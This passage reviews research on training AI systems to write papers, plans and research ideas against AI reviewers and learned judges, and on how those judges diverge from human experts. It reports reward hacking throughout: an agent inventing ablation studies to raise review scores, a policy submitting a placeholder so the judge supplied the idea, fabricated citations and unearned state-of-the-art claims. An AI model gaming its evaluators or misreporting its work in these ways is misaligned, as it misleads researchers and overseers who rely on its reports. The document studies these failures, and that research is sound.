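CycleReviewer scored the winners 1.33 points above accepted papers, but people scored them 1.64 points below. People also scored the winners lower than the average ICLR 2024 submission, which human reviewers gave 5.54.

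These two differences are not directly comparable. CycleReviewer's figure for accepted papers covers several conferences, while the human figure comes from the original reviewers at ICLR 2024. The three experts rated no human-written papers, so they may simply be stricter than those reviewers. They also rated at most 30 different CycleResearcher papers.

The results for AI Scientist offer a fairer comparison, because the same experts rated both systems. CycleReviewer scored CycleResearcher's winners 2.7 points higher than AI Scientist's papers, while the experts scored them 1.2 points higher, less than half as much. However, the two AI Scientist samples were small and may have contained different papers.

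Experts didn't rate CycleResearcher's unselected papers, so the experiment can't show whether selection helped. If experts would have given those papers 4.3, choosing the best of 100 raised the expert score by half a point, far less than the simulated gain of 1.66. If they would have given them 5.3, selection lowered the score. Some gap between simulated and expert scores would appear in any case, because best-of-n favours papers that the judge overrates by chance.

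CycleReviewer and the human experts rated presentation similarly, but CycleReviewer seems to have overrated the papers' contribution. On a scale from 1 to 4, it gave the 12-billion-parameter policy's papers 2.71 for soundness, 2.70 for presentation and 2.60 for contribution before selection. The experts gave the selected papers 2.6, 2.8 and 2.2.

Even a human score of 4.8 may be too high. Weng and colleagues asked the experts to scrutinise the experimental design, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether an experiment was run.

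Another AI reviewer, DeepReviewer, scored CycleResearcher's papers lower than CycleReviewer did. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepReviewer gave six public CycleResearcher papers an average of 3.92 on the same nominal scale. DeepReviewer may be stricter in general, but its lower score is also consistent with the policy having learned to produce what CycleReviewer in particular rewards.

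### Why can a good predictor be a poor target?

CycleReviewer seemed reliable before anyone optimised against it. It predicted acceptance decisions on human-written papers with 74.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for individual human reviewers. Its scores were also closer than an individual reviewer's to the average of the other reviewers' scores, with a mean squared error of 1.43 against 2.34.

CycleReviewer's lower error doesn't show that it judges papers better than a person does. One reviewer's score contains noise, and so does the average it is compared with. A program that gave every paper the same middling score would avoid the noise in individual scores, and it would beat individual reviewers on this measure whenever their noise varied more than the papers' true quality. CycleReviewer did learn to tell papers apart, as its accuracy on decisions shows.

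The more serious problem is that these tests used papers by people, most of whom presumably ran the experiments they described. A detailed results section is a reasonable sign of careful work in such papers, but not when the author is a policy that gets the same reward for inventing the results. A reviewer can therefore remain just as accurate on human papers while the policy increasingly writes papers that the reviewer misjudges.

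Overall accuracy can also hide the type of error that matters most. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, built an Automated Reviewer for a later version of AI Scientist. It writes five reviews and then makes a decision in the role of a conference's area chair. They compared its decisions on ICLR 2025 papers, published after its training data ended, with human decisions from an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021:

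| | Automated Reviewer (%) | Human reviewers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted | 83 | 48 |
| Other papers accepted | 52 | 17 |
| Balanced accuracy | 66 | 66 |

Here a "good" paper is one that the conference accepted. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of other papers rejected. Human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer tie on this measure because their errors offset each other. People reject many good papers, while the Automated Reviewer accepts many weak ones.

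Suppose that 10 out of 100 AI-written papers deserve acceptance and that the same error rates apply. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 good papers and 47 others, so 15% of its acceptances would be correct. Human reviewers would accept about 5 good papers and 15 others, so 24% of their acceptances would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce wrong acceptances, but a policy trained on the underlying score would still move towards whatever the reviewer overrates.

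Yamada and colleagues also submitted three papers from this version of AI Scientist to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' consent. One received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

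This result roughly matches the ratings of the Automated Reviewer, which put the average paper written with recent models close to the borderline for workshops. But people had chosen the three submissions for their topic, working code and formatting, not for their simulated scores. The submissions are therefore evidence about how well an AI reviewer predicts human judgements, but they provide little evidence about what happens when papers are optimised to please it.

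### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-REVal* that AI reviewers can follow human opinion on human-written papers and still overrate AI-written ones. They first tested three models on 100 human-written ICLR submissions, half of them accepted. The models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.40 to 0.59, and the models correctly predicted 66% to 80% of acceptance decisions.

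Li and colleagues then compared another 100 human papers with 100 AI-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers and predicted the experimental results instead of running the experiments. To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues capped the improvement in each AI paper at the level reported in its human counterpart.

| AI reviewer | Human papers accepted (%) | AI papers accepted (%) | AI papers' lead in average score |
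|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 56 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 71 | 0.17 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 47 | 71 | 0.14 |

Li and colleagues tested whether people shared this preference, using the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. Thirteen annotators with graduate-level training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who wrote them, with two annotators judging each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

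The check suggests that people didn't share the AI reviewers' clear preference for these AI papers. It doesn't establish that the human papers were better, because a split of 17 judgements to 10 could easily be chance. The disagreement is probably smaller for typical pairs, since Li and colleagues picked pairs where the AI reviewers were most likely to have overrated the AI paper.

Style explains part of the preference. When a language model rewrote 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing their reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Preference optimisation raised CycleResearcher's score from its own reviewer by about as much, though the two scales may differ. The AI-written papers were also shorter and used a more varied vocabulary, so the familiar preference for longer text doesn't explain their advantage.

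Revising a paper in response to AI reviews also raised its score, and in this case people found some real improvement. Li and colleagues looked at complaints that appeared in AI reviews of the original papers but not of the revised versions. Annotators examined 174 that rewriting alone could have fixed, and found that the revisions had resolved 81 of them but not the other 93. Some of the 93 may have disappeared only because AI reviews vary between runs, but a policy would receive the same reward for these as for real corrections.

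AI reviewers also seem to undervalue papers about failures and risks, such as audits for bias or studies of how to bypass a model's safeguards. Li and colleagues matched these papers with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same human scores. The three AI reviewers scored the papers about failures between 0.31 and 0.48 points lower. Training a policy on such scores would encourage it to avoid these subjects or to present its own negative results more favourably.

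GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro favoured papers that DeepSeek models had written, so the AI reviewers' preference for AI-written papers can't be only a preference for their own writing. CycleResearcher's scores show no sign of self-preference either. Its largest policy came from the same base model as CycleReviewer but scored lower than the two smaller policies.

### Reviewers that disagree with people and with one another

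Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, let researchers compare AI and human reviewers on papers with AI as the main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 253 complete submissions on a scale of 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest average scores, without seeing the AI reviews.

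| AI reviewer | Average score, all submissions | Average distance from the human score, top 79 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The organisers gave all three models the same instructions, which they had refined to align AI scores with human scores on ordinary ICLR papers. Gemini's scores still differed from the experts' by more than half the length of the scale. One Gemini review described a paper as "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors had shown only their positive results. Part of the gap comes from selection, because only papers that the AI reviewers rated highly reached the experts. Training a policy repeats a similar selection many times.

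The AI reviewers were useful in other ways. They caught abstracts that named a different main finding from the rest of the paper, and statistics in the text that didn't match those in a table. An AI reviewer can find these inconsistencies without knowing what happened in the experiment. Training a policy against such a reviewer may teach it to avoid contradictions, which would improve honest papers but also make invented results harder to spot.

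### When feedback leads to invented experiments

A model can exploit an AI reviewer without any change to its weights. Miyai and colleagues built Jr. AI Scientist, which starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve on the method, and writes up the results. During development, when an AI reviewer criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Ablation studies test a method with one part removed.

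The reviewer reasonably complained that studies were missing, and the honest response was to run them or admit the omission. But the reviewer saw only the manuscript, so it gave credit for a description of the work. *BadScientist* (2025), which Miyai and colleagues cite, also reports that fabricated papers have passed AI review.

Telling the agent not to invent data wasn't enough to stop it. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the experiments that had been run helped more, because it then had real results to report. Even then, some finished papers described minor experiments that nobody had run, usually in supporting analyses, which readers are less likely to check than the main results.

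A paper that an AI reviewer scores higher can contain more false claims. Miyai and colleagues generated 18 papers, and for one of their three starting papers they checked the candidates by hand against the code and results. They chose a version that DeepReviewer had scored 6 over versions scored 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring versions contained more false figures and claims. Choosing by score alone would have selected a less truthful paper, though this is a single case and doesn't establish a trend.

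However, AI reviewers at Agents4Science rejected earlier papers from the same system, citing small improvements, limited novelty and too few comparisons with other methods. But they praised the papers' thorough ablation studies.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

AI authors can also use citations to look thorough without doing the work. The Agents4Science organisers searched the web for every reference in the 253 submissions and found at least one suspicious reference in about 56% of the submissions. Counting references doesn't show whether any were invented. Weng and colleagues reported that CycleResearcher's papers had 37.8 references on average, against 8.2 for AI Scientist, and treated this as a sign of better grounding in the literature. CycleResearcher does have less need to invent sources, because it starts with a real reference list.

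Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether post-training encourages fabrication. Post-training is all training after a base model has learned to predict text, including preference optimisation. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

The main experiment used 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. Twelve versions of open models answered each question, four from each of three model families: a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version after preference optimisation and a final release. Each version answered under four prompts: a neutral one, one that asked for at least two citations, one that asked only for a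 longer answer, and one that said uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.

Asking for citations raised the share of post-trained models' answers with at least one fake citation from about 34% under the neutral prompt to 74%. Asking for a longer answer raised it to about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Allowing the models to be uncertain reduced the share of answers with any citation from 68% under the neutral prompt to 32%, across all twelve models.

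In the three base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, but this doesn't make them more honest, because they rarely cited anything and often didn't follow the request. In a fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, the rate rose from 48% to 72%, much as in the post-trained models.

Over the whole of post-training, the estimated fabrication rate on questions about obscure sources rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. But much of the increase had already appeared after the models learned to imitate example answers, before preference optimisation began. By then, the odds of a fake citation were about 10 times those of the base models. They were 17 times as high after preference optimisation, and no higher in the final releases. Preference optimisation may have increased fabrication, but it doesn't seem to have started it.

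Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most for obscure sources, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't recall it. Neither of two tests found this effect. The first was too small to rule it out, but the second was larger, with 15 models, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

In another experiment, Naboulsi tested if a judge that never checks whether sources exist would reward fabricating citations. The judge was a simple scoring model fitted to surface features of citations, such as their number and format. On a model family it had not seen, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the judge was mostly rewarding quantity. The experiment shows that a plausible proxy score would favour models that fabricate more, but not that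 any developer trained on such a score.

The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge with web access classified most of the doubtful cases. In a sample of 150 citations, the judge flagged 78% of those that Naboulsi had marked as fabricated, and 78% of its flags were correct according to Naboulsi's labels, which nobody else checked. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to leading systems.

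Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". A reward may have favoured invented citations, but post-trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that tries to supply two citations without being able to look them up will invent some even if no reward favoured invention. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards, one that counts citations and another that checks whether the sources exist.

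## Does training on learned preferences produce better research ideas and plans?

Training on learned preferences has produced research plans that experts prefer overall, although the same experts find them less feasible and less clear. The evidence for better research ideas is weaker because it comes from a few people or from language models alone. Unlike CycleResearcher's papers, plans and ideas describe work that nobody has done yet, so a judge has to predict whether it would succeed.

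### Grading plans against hidden rubrics

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained language models to write a plan for a given research goal. Their method turns published papers into training exercises:

1. Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and writes up to three exercises. Each contains a research goal, 15 rubric items that a good plan should meet, and a reference solution.
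2. Claude-4-Sonnet cuts each rubric to ten items and keeps the best exercise.
3. The policy sees only the goal. It can reason at any length, but its plan must not exceed 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of the original model grades the plan against the hidden rubric.

One goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric requires the plan to include a rule for when to stop revising, a requirement not stated in the goal. Checking for such a rule is easier than thinking to include one, so a model can usefully grade plans that are as good as or better than its own.

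The grader also applies seven general guidelines, for example that a plan should be specific, justified and efficient in cost and effort. A rubric item counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of these guidelines. The reward is the share of items met, minus 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format. An 800-word plan is too long, so it gets zero even if it meets all ten items. Goel and colleagues added the length limit because plans grew much longer in early runs, as often happens when models are trained on rubrics.

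Goel and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 6,872 goals from machine learning papers. A frozen copy of the model graded its plans, and these grades rose throughout training. Claude-4-Sonnet's grades for plans on separate goals stopped showing improvement at around step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the frozen copy, the weaker grader, to score them too highly. The researchers therefore kept the policy from step 100.

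Goel and colleagues did not train the policy on Claude-4-Sonnet's scores, but they did use the model to help choose the exercises and decide when to stop training. Their study with human experts, which they ran once at the end, was the only check that played no part in development.

### What did the experts prefer?

In the study, 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

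| Criterion | Trained model's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0 |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1 |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4 |
| Soundness | 72.5 |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7 |
| Feasibility | 36.4 |

The overall win rate has a margin of error of 5.3 points, so the preference is clear. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means that a plan has only minor mistakes. Nobody carried out the plans, so any effect on research outcomes is a prediction.

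Verdicts on individual goals were much noisier. All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of them. If each expert had independently picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time, whatever the goal, they would have agreed on about 37 goals and preferred the trained model's plan for 34 of them, ignoring ties. The experts seem to have shared a general preference for the trained model but agreed little about which particular plans were better.

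A jury of three language models, following the same instructions, agreed only modestly with the experts (kappa 0.297). Suppose the jury and the experts each preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals. They would agree on 58% of goals by chance, and a kappa of 0.297 would mean they agreed on about 70%. A program that always picked the trained model's plan would agree with the experts just as often. Noise in the experts' verdicts also lowers the kappa, since no judge can predict the random part. Goel and colleagues conclude that the jury is noisy for single plans but useful for comparing models on average.

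The rubric is a likely cause of the lower feasibility. Most items describe something a plan should contain or do, so an extra experiment can earn credit. The guideline on cost and effort should have discouraged unnecessary steps, but the frozen grader applied it badly. The efficiency scores it gave rose during training, while those from Claude-4-Sonnet, the held-out grader, fell. The problem was therefore visible before any expert saw a plan, but stopping at step 100 didn't solve it.

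Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from eight fields, but only the jury assessed the results. Training on medical papers improved scores on machine learning goals by 15%. The medical model also did better on preprints than the model trained on them, perhaps because the preprints had not passed peer review. Alternatively, training may mainly teach a thorough, detailed style of plan that graders score highly in any field.

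### Why did removing the KL penalty help?

Goel and colleagues trained their main model without a KL penalty, after testing the choice on a policy with 4 billion parameters. Here the 30-billion-parameter model was the grader during training, and Claude-4-Sonnet provided the held-out scores:

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter policy | Rubric items met (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0 |
| Trained to imitate reference solutions | 3.4 |
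| Rubric reward, no KL penalty | 29.7 |
| Rubric reward with KL penalty | 23.3 |
| Rubric reward without goal-specific items | 20.9 |
| Rubric reward without general guidelines | 19.8 |

The simplest explanation is that the penalised policy had not moved as far when both runs ended at 200 steps. If Gao and colleagues' finding about KL penalties holds here, the penalised run may just have been at an earlier point on the same curve. Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence would test this.

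The small policy also started out weak, meeting only 12.0% of the items, so a penalty for moving away from its starting point would have kept it close to poor plans. Its grader was a larger model, whose mistakes may have been harder to exploit, and the word limit had already blocked the most obvious exploit. These conditions favour a weak penalty or none, but they don't hold for every policy. In the main run, the grader was a copy of the policy's starting point, and the policy began to overoptimise after about 120 steps.

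Goel and colleagues read the small policy's plans to look for reward hacking. They found that plans from the version without the penalty had more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. No experts compared the two versions, though, so the 6.4-point gain is based only on Claude-4-Sonnet's grading.

That opinion rewards detail. The reference solutions, which summarise what the papers' researchers did, met only 24.1% of the items, less than the best small policy. Goel and colleagues explain that Llama-4-Maverick left out important details when it wrote the summaries, so the result doesn't mean that the policy planned better than the researchers.

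### When the judge supplies the missing idea

A judge can be easy to exploit even when it has a good answer to compare against. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) took research questions from accepted machine learning papers and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy to propose an idea for each. The judge compared each proposal with the paper's own idea and gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise.

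Salimi and colleagues chose this reward because language models are better at detecting similarity than novelty. But it rewards rediscovering the paper's idea, so an excellent idea that differs from it scores zero, just as a useless one does. They acknowledge that the reward may favour proposals that resemble well-known work.

In one run, the average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes over the training data), then rose sharply to almost 1 by the eleventh. The policy had stopped proposing ideas and instead wrote a placeholder phrase marking where the answer would go. While reasoning about this empty proposal, the judge supplied an idea based on the paper it had been given. It then compared its own idea with the paper, found a match and gave the policy full credit.

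Salimi and colleagues discovered the exploit by reading outputs that had earned a reward of 1, and changed the judge to stop it. A check for empty answers would catch this trick, but a proposal that only hints at the right method would be harder to catch, because a judge that knows the method may read it into the proposal. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric judges made a similar error when they credited answers with things the answers didn't state.

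The final judge consists of three copies of GPT-OSS-120B with different instructions. Two "Analysts" break the proposal and the paper's idea into their main methods and debate whether they match. An "Evaluator" then reads the debate and decides. The debate can correct a careless initial judgement. In one example, an Analyst argued for rejecting a proposal because it left out a proof and an application, then agreed with the other Analyst that these were secondary. The debate may not correct errors that come from the shared model, a problem that can also occur in ensembles with a shared backbone.

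### What can a reused test set prove?

Salimi and colleagues compared judges on 177 proposals from earlier training runs, some of them reward-hacked. Seven experts had labelled whether each proposal matched its paper. A judge that decided in a single call had a precision of 0.85 (the share of its acceptances that were correct) and a recall of 0.49 (the share of true matches that it accepted). The final judge had a higher precision of 1.00 but a lower recall of 0.30, and its overall accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the single-call judge.

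Precision matters more than recall here, because the policy learns something false from every wrong acceptance. But the reported figures imply that the perfect precision score is based on only about 17 acceptances, out of about 56 true matches in the set. Even on a fresh set, 17 correct acceptances out of 17 would be compatible with a true error rate among acceptances of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence.

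The set was also not a fresh test, because Salimi and colleagues had already used it to compare more than 50 prompts. A judge whose true precision was 0.85 would get 17 acceptances right in a row about 6% of the time, so about three out of 50 such judges would do so by luck. Salimi and colleagues ran each judge five times, which reduces the randomness in its answers but adds no new cases.

The gain is probably not all luck, because versions with two, four and six Analysts all reached a precision of 1.00. Greater strictness could explain much of it. A version with no Evaluator also had perfect precision, but it accepted only 3% of the true matches.

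Precision also falls when true matches are rare. Almost a third of the test set were true matches, but the near-zero rewards early in training suggest that the policy seldom produced one. The final judge accepted none of the roughly 121 non-matching proposals in the test set, but its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 2.4%. If it were that high, recall were 0.30 and 2% of the policy's ideas truly matched, about 80% of the rewards would go to ideas that don't match.

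The 177 cases are good evidence that the final judge rejects exploits that earlier policies found. To learn whether a policy trained against this judge finds new exploits, experts would have to label that policy's outputs.

### Did people like the rediscovered ideas?

The human evaluation used 30 open research questions from PhD candidates in computer science. Experts rated anonymised ideas from 1 to 5:

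| Source of the ideas | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Model trained to imitate papers' ideas | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| GPT Researcher, an agent that searches the web | 2.47 | 3.17 | 2.69 |
| Model trained with the debate reward | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

Salimi and colleagues write that their ideas are more novel and more feasible. Their table supports the claim about novelty but not the one about feasibility, where both the original model and GPT Researcher scored higher. They report these average scores without margins of error, so small differences may be due to chance.

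The comparison also mixes the effects of training and selection. The trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it considered most novel. When a larger Qwen model rated ideas for another set of questions, training raised novelty from 3.77 to 4.14, and selection raised it to 4.28. Most of the gain in that test came from training, but the human ratings don't separate the two effects.

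Both human studies so far found lower feasibility, though they used different rewards. Salimi and colleagues told their judge to ignore datasets, metrics and experimental set-ups, where many practical problems would show.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Researchers disagree about which ideas are worth pursuing, so a reward based on one general standard may suit none of them. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model and policy for each of five judges, who were two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Five language models each wrote one idea for each of 400 real requests for research ideas. The judges then rated all 2,000 ideas.

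The reward models show how far these tastes differ. The table gives their accuracy at predicting which of two ideas a PhD researcher had rated higher:

| Source of the reward model's training ratings | Accuracy for PhD 1 (%) | Accuracy for PhD 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5 | 53.0 |
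| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.8 |

The two people's ratings predicted each other fairly well, but ratings from two of the three language models predicted PhD 2's little or no better than guessing. Part of this gap may arise because only the reward models trained on language models' ratings also read a literature review. Gu and colleagues also used these test requests to decide when to stop training each reward model, which slightly favours the matched ones. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about any study in which only language models judge research ideas.

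The policy is a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. Its reward combines the predicted taste score with several penalties:

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

The quality judge, a frozen model with 27 billion parameters, gives each idea separate scores from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters. For example, an idea with a taste score of 4.8 and quality scores of 2, 1, 3, 2 and 3 has penalties totalling 2.25, which leaves a reward of 2.55. An idea with a taste score of 4.2 and a 3 for every quality loses 1.25 and gets a reward of 2.95, so the policy learns to prefer it.

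Gu and colleagues expected the policy to exploit the reward model through polished wording, repackaged literature and claims about experiments nobody had run. The quality judge targets the last two. To remove the benefit of polish, another frozen copy of the same 27-billion-parameter model rewrites each idea in plain language before the reward model scores it. They instruct the rewriter not to change the scientific content, but say its reliability needs further study. If it turned a vague idea into a precise one, the policy would get credit for the rewriter's work, much as Salimi and colleagues' policy got credit for the judge's work.

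They removed one part at a time and asked Terra to compare the resulting ideas with those of the full system, on 76 requests kept out of policy training. The full system won 69 comparisons against the version without the quality judge, 51 against the version without the taste score, and 45 against the version without rewriting. The 95% interval for the last win rate is about 48% to 70%, which includes 50%, so the result doesn't establish that rewriting helps.

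Terra's ratings had also trained the reward model used in this test, so Terra's verdicts show whether the policy pleases Terra but are not independent evidence that the ideas are good. Terra usually preferred the full system's ideas, with 69 wins, to those of a policy that pursued predicted taste without quality penalties. This suggests that the policy without penalties had exploited errors in the reward model's predictions of Terra's taste. Removing the quality judge also did more harm than removing the taste score, so general quality checks may account for much of the system's success.

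For an outside comparison, each judge chose between ideas from the policy trained on their ratings and ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model:

| Judge | Wins for the trained policy | Win rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 19 of 30 | 63.3 | 46–78 |
| PhD 2 | 17 of 30 | 56.7 | 39–73 |

Both intervals include 50%, so neither researcher showed a clear preference. Pooling the 60 verdicts gives a win rate of 60%, with an interval of about 47% to 71%, which also includes 50%. Detecting a true win rate of 63% with 80% power would take more than 100 comparisons per researcher. The three language models also preferred their policies to GPT-4.1, in 57% to 68% of 76 comparisons each.

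It is also unclear how much the PhD researchers' taste contributed. The reward models for people predict ratings from −2 to 2, while those for language models predict totals from 0 to 7. The five quality penalties can add up to 5 in both cases, so they are larger relative to the ratings for people. Each language model preferred the policy trained for it to those trained for the other two, but Gu and colleagues did not run this test with the researchers.

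### Training on citations

Citations provide far more data than individual researchers can, and they reflect many people's decisions about which work to build on. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had clearly more citations. They trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy on test pairs from 58% to 77%, counting only answers that stayed the same when the papers swapped places.

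This judge then supplied the reward for Scientific Thinker, a policy that reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up idea. The policy writes eight ideas, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. An idea that wins five gets 0.71, however good the group is overall.

Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on whether the trained policy's ideas were better than the original model's. They also trained policies with a judge that had never learned from citations. For policies with 30 billion parameters, the win rates were:

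| Judge used in training | Seed papers from the training period (%) | Later seed papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Citation-trained judge | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Same model without citation training | 73.0 | 70.5 |

Most of the improvement over 50% therefore appeared without any citation data. Learning from citations added 8.5 to 12.5 points. The rest came from optimising for an ordinary language model's predictions of which idea would attract more citations, and the three evaluators may largely share those predictions.

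The evaluators also received the same prompt as the judge used in training, which was to pick the paper with the higher citation count from a pair. They may share the judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for fashionable topics or sweeping claims. Tong and colleagues point out that the three evaluators' majority vote was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but CycleReviewer was also accurate on papers by people and still overrated papers written to score well with it.

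Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no people judged Scientific Thinker's ideas and that nobody carried them out. The results show that training can make a policy's ideas look more citable to other language models. It is hard to guess whether researchers would want to pursue those ideas, because people and models agreed only weakly in *TIGER*.

One weakness of this approach is that a judge comparing papers on different problems can succeed by recognising popular topics. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) addresses this with a reward model that predicts, from a research goal and an idea, which of five levels of yearly citations the paper reached. The model was right 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5.

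The topic still seems to matter a great deal. A simple statistical model that used only the words of the research goal was right 34% of the time, and adding the idea raised this to only 36%. Although a policy can't change its goal, it can fill its idea with terms common in highly cited papers.

Kale and colleagues trained the reward model on one half of the papers in their dataset and the policy on the other half. This prevents the reward model from memorising citation counts for the papers that the policy's training goals came from. The policy can still exploit general patterns that the reward model learned wrongly, because those patterns apply to both halves.

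Three GPT models then judged whether each generated idea was at least comparable in expected impact to the idea in the real paper. By majority vote, the share that passed rose from 30.7% for the original model to 51.7% after reinforcement learning. All three judges ranked the trained model first, but GPT-4.1 passed 81.8% of its ideas while GPT-5.1 passed 19.9%. No people took part in this evaluation either.

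One published example is an idea for software that detects fake faces. The policy had instructions not to discuss expected outcomes or use terms such as "state-of-the-art". After training, it nevertheless wrote that its method achieves state-of-the-art results on two datasets, although nobody had built the method. The original model made no such claim in its idea for the same goal. Kale and colleagues present the trained policy's idea as more impactful because of its technical detail. A single example can't show that the reward encouraged the false claim, but neither the reward model nor the evaluators' instructions included a specific check for invented results.

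## Does scoring research by experiments instead of opinion remove the problem?

Scoring research by experiments removes part of the problem, because a method that doesn't work gets a poor result no matter how well its proposal reads. But an AI agent can exploit a measurement just as it can exploit a reviewer, and people still have to decide what to measure and what the result means.

Experiments provide evidence that a judge can't get from the text of a plan or paper. *ResearchGym* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents propose a method and then test it in working research code. It gives two more reasons for objective scores: superficial novelty can fool language models that judge ideas, and the models' ratings correlate poorly with how the ideas turn out.

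### What happened when experts carried out the ideas?

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas that other experts had already rated as written proposals. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher chose preferred topics and was given a random idea within them, without knowing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

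| Criterion (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, scores for the AI ideas fell by at least one point more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria, and each difference was statistically significant. The AI ideas therefore lost their lead, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. When each idea counts once, the remaining gaps between AI and human scores could be due to chance. Some gaps become significant if all 181 reviews count separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

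Before the experiments, reviewers often gave an idea credit on the assumption that it would work. One reviewer thought an AI idea would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that their success was hard to predict. After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered the measured performance. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

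Six of the AI ideas included human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. A planned study with native speakers was a major reason for one idea's high excitement score. A proposal can thus earn credit for an ambitious experiment that its author will never have to run. Leaving out these six ideas didn't change the conclusions, though, so the replacements explain only a small part of the gap.

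The researchers spent fewer hours on AI ideas than on human ones (94 versus 113), but reviewers rated the code equally good and equally faithful to the original proposals. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the gap may differ in other fields, and it might be smaller with a newer model.

For most criteria, the early ratings correlated only weakly with the later ones. Among AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, though with 24 ideas that could be chance. A reward model that perfectly predicted these experts' excitement would have been poor at predicting which ideas worked.

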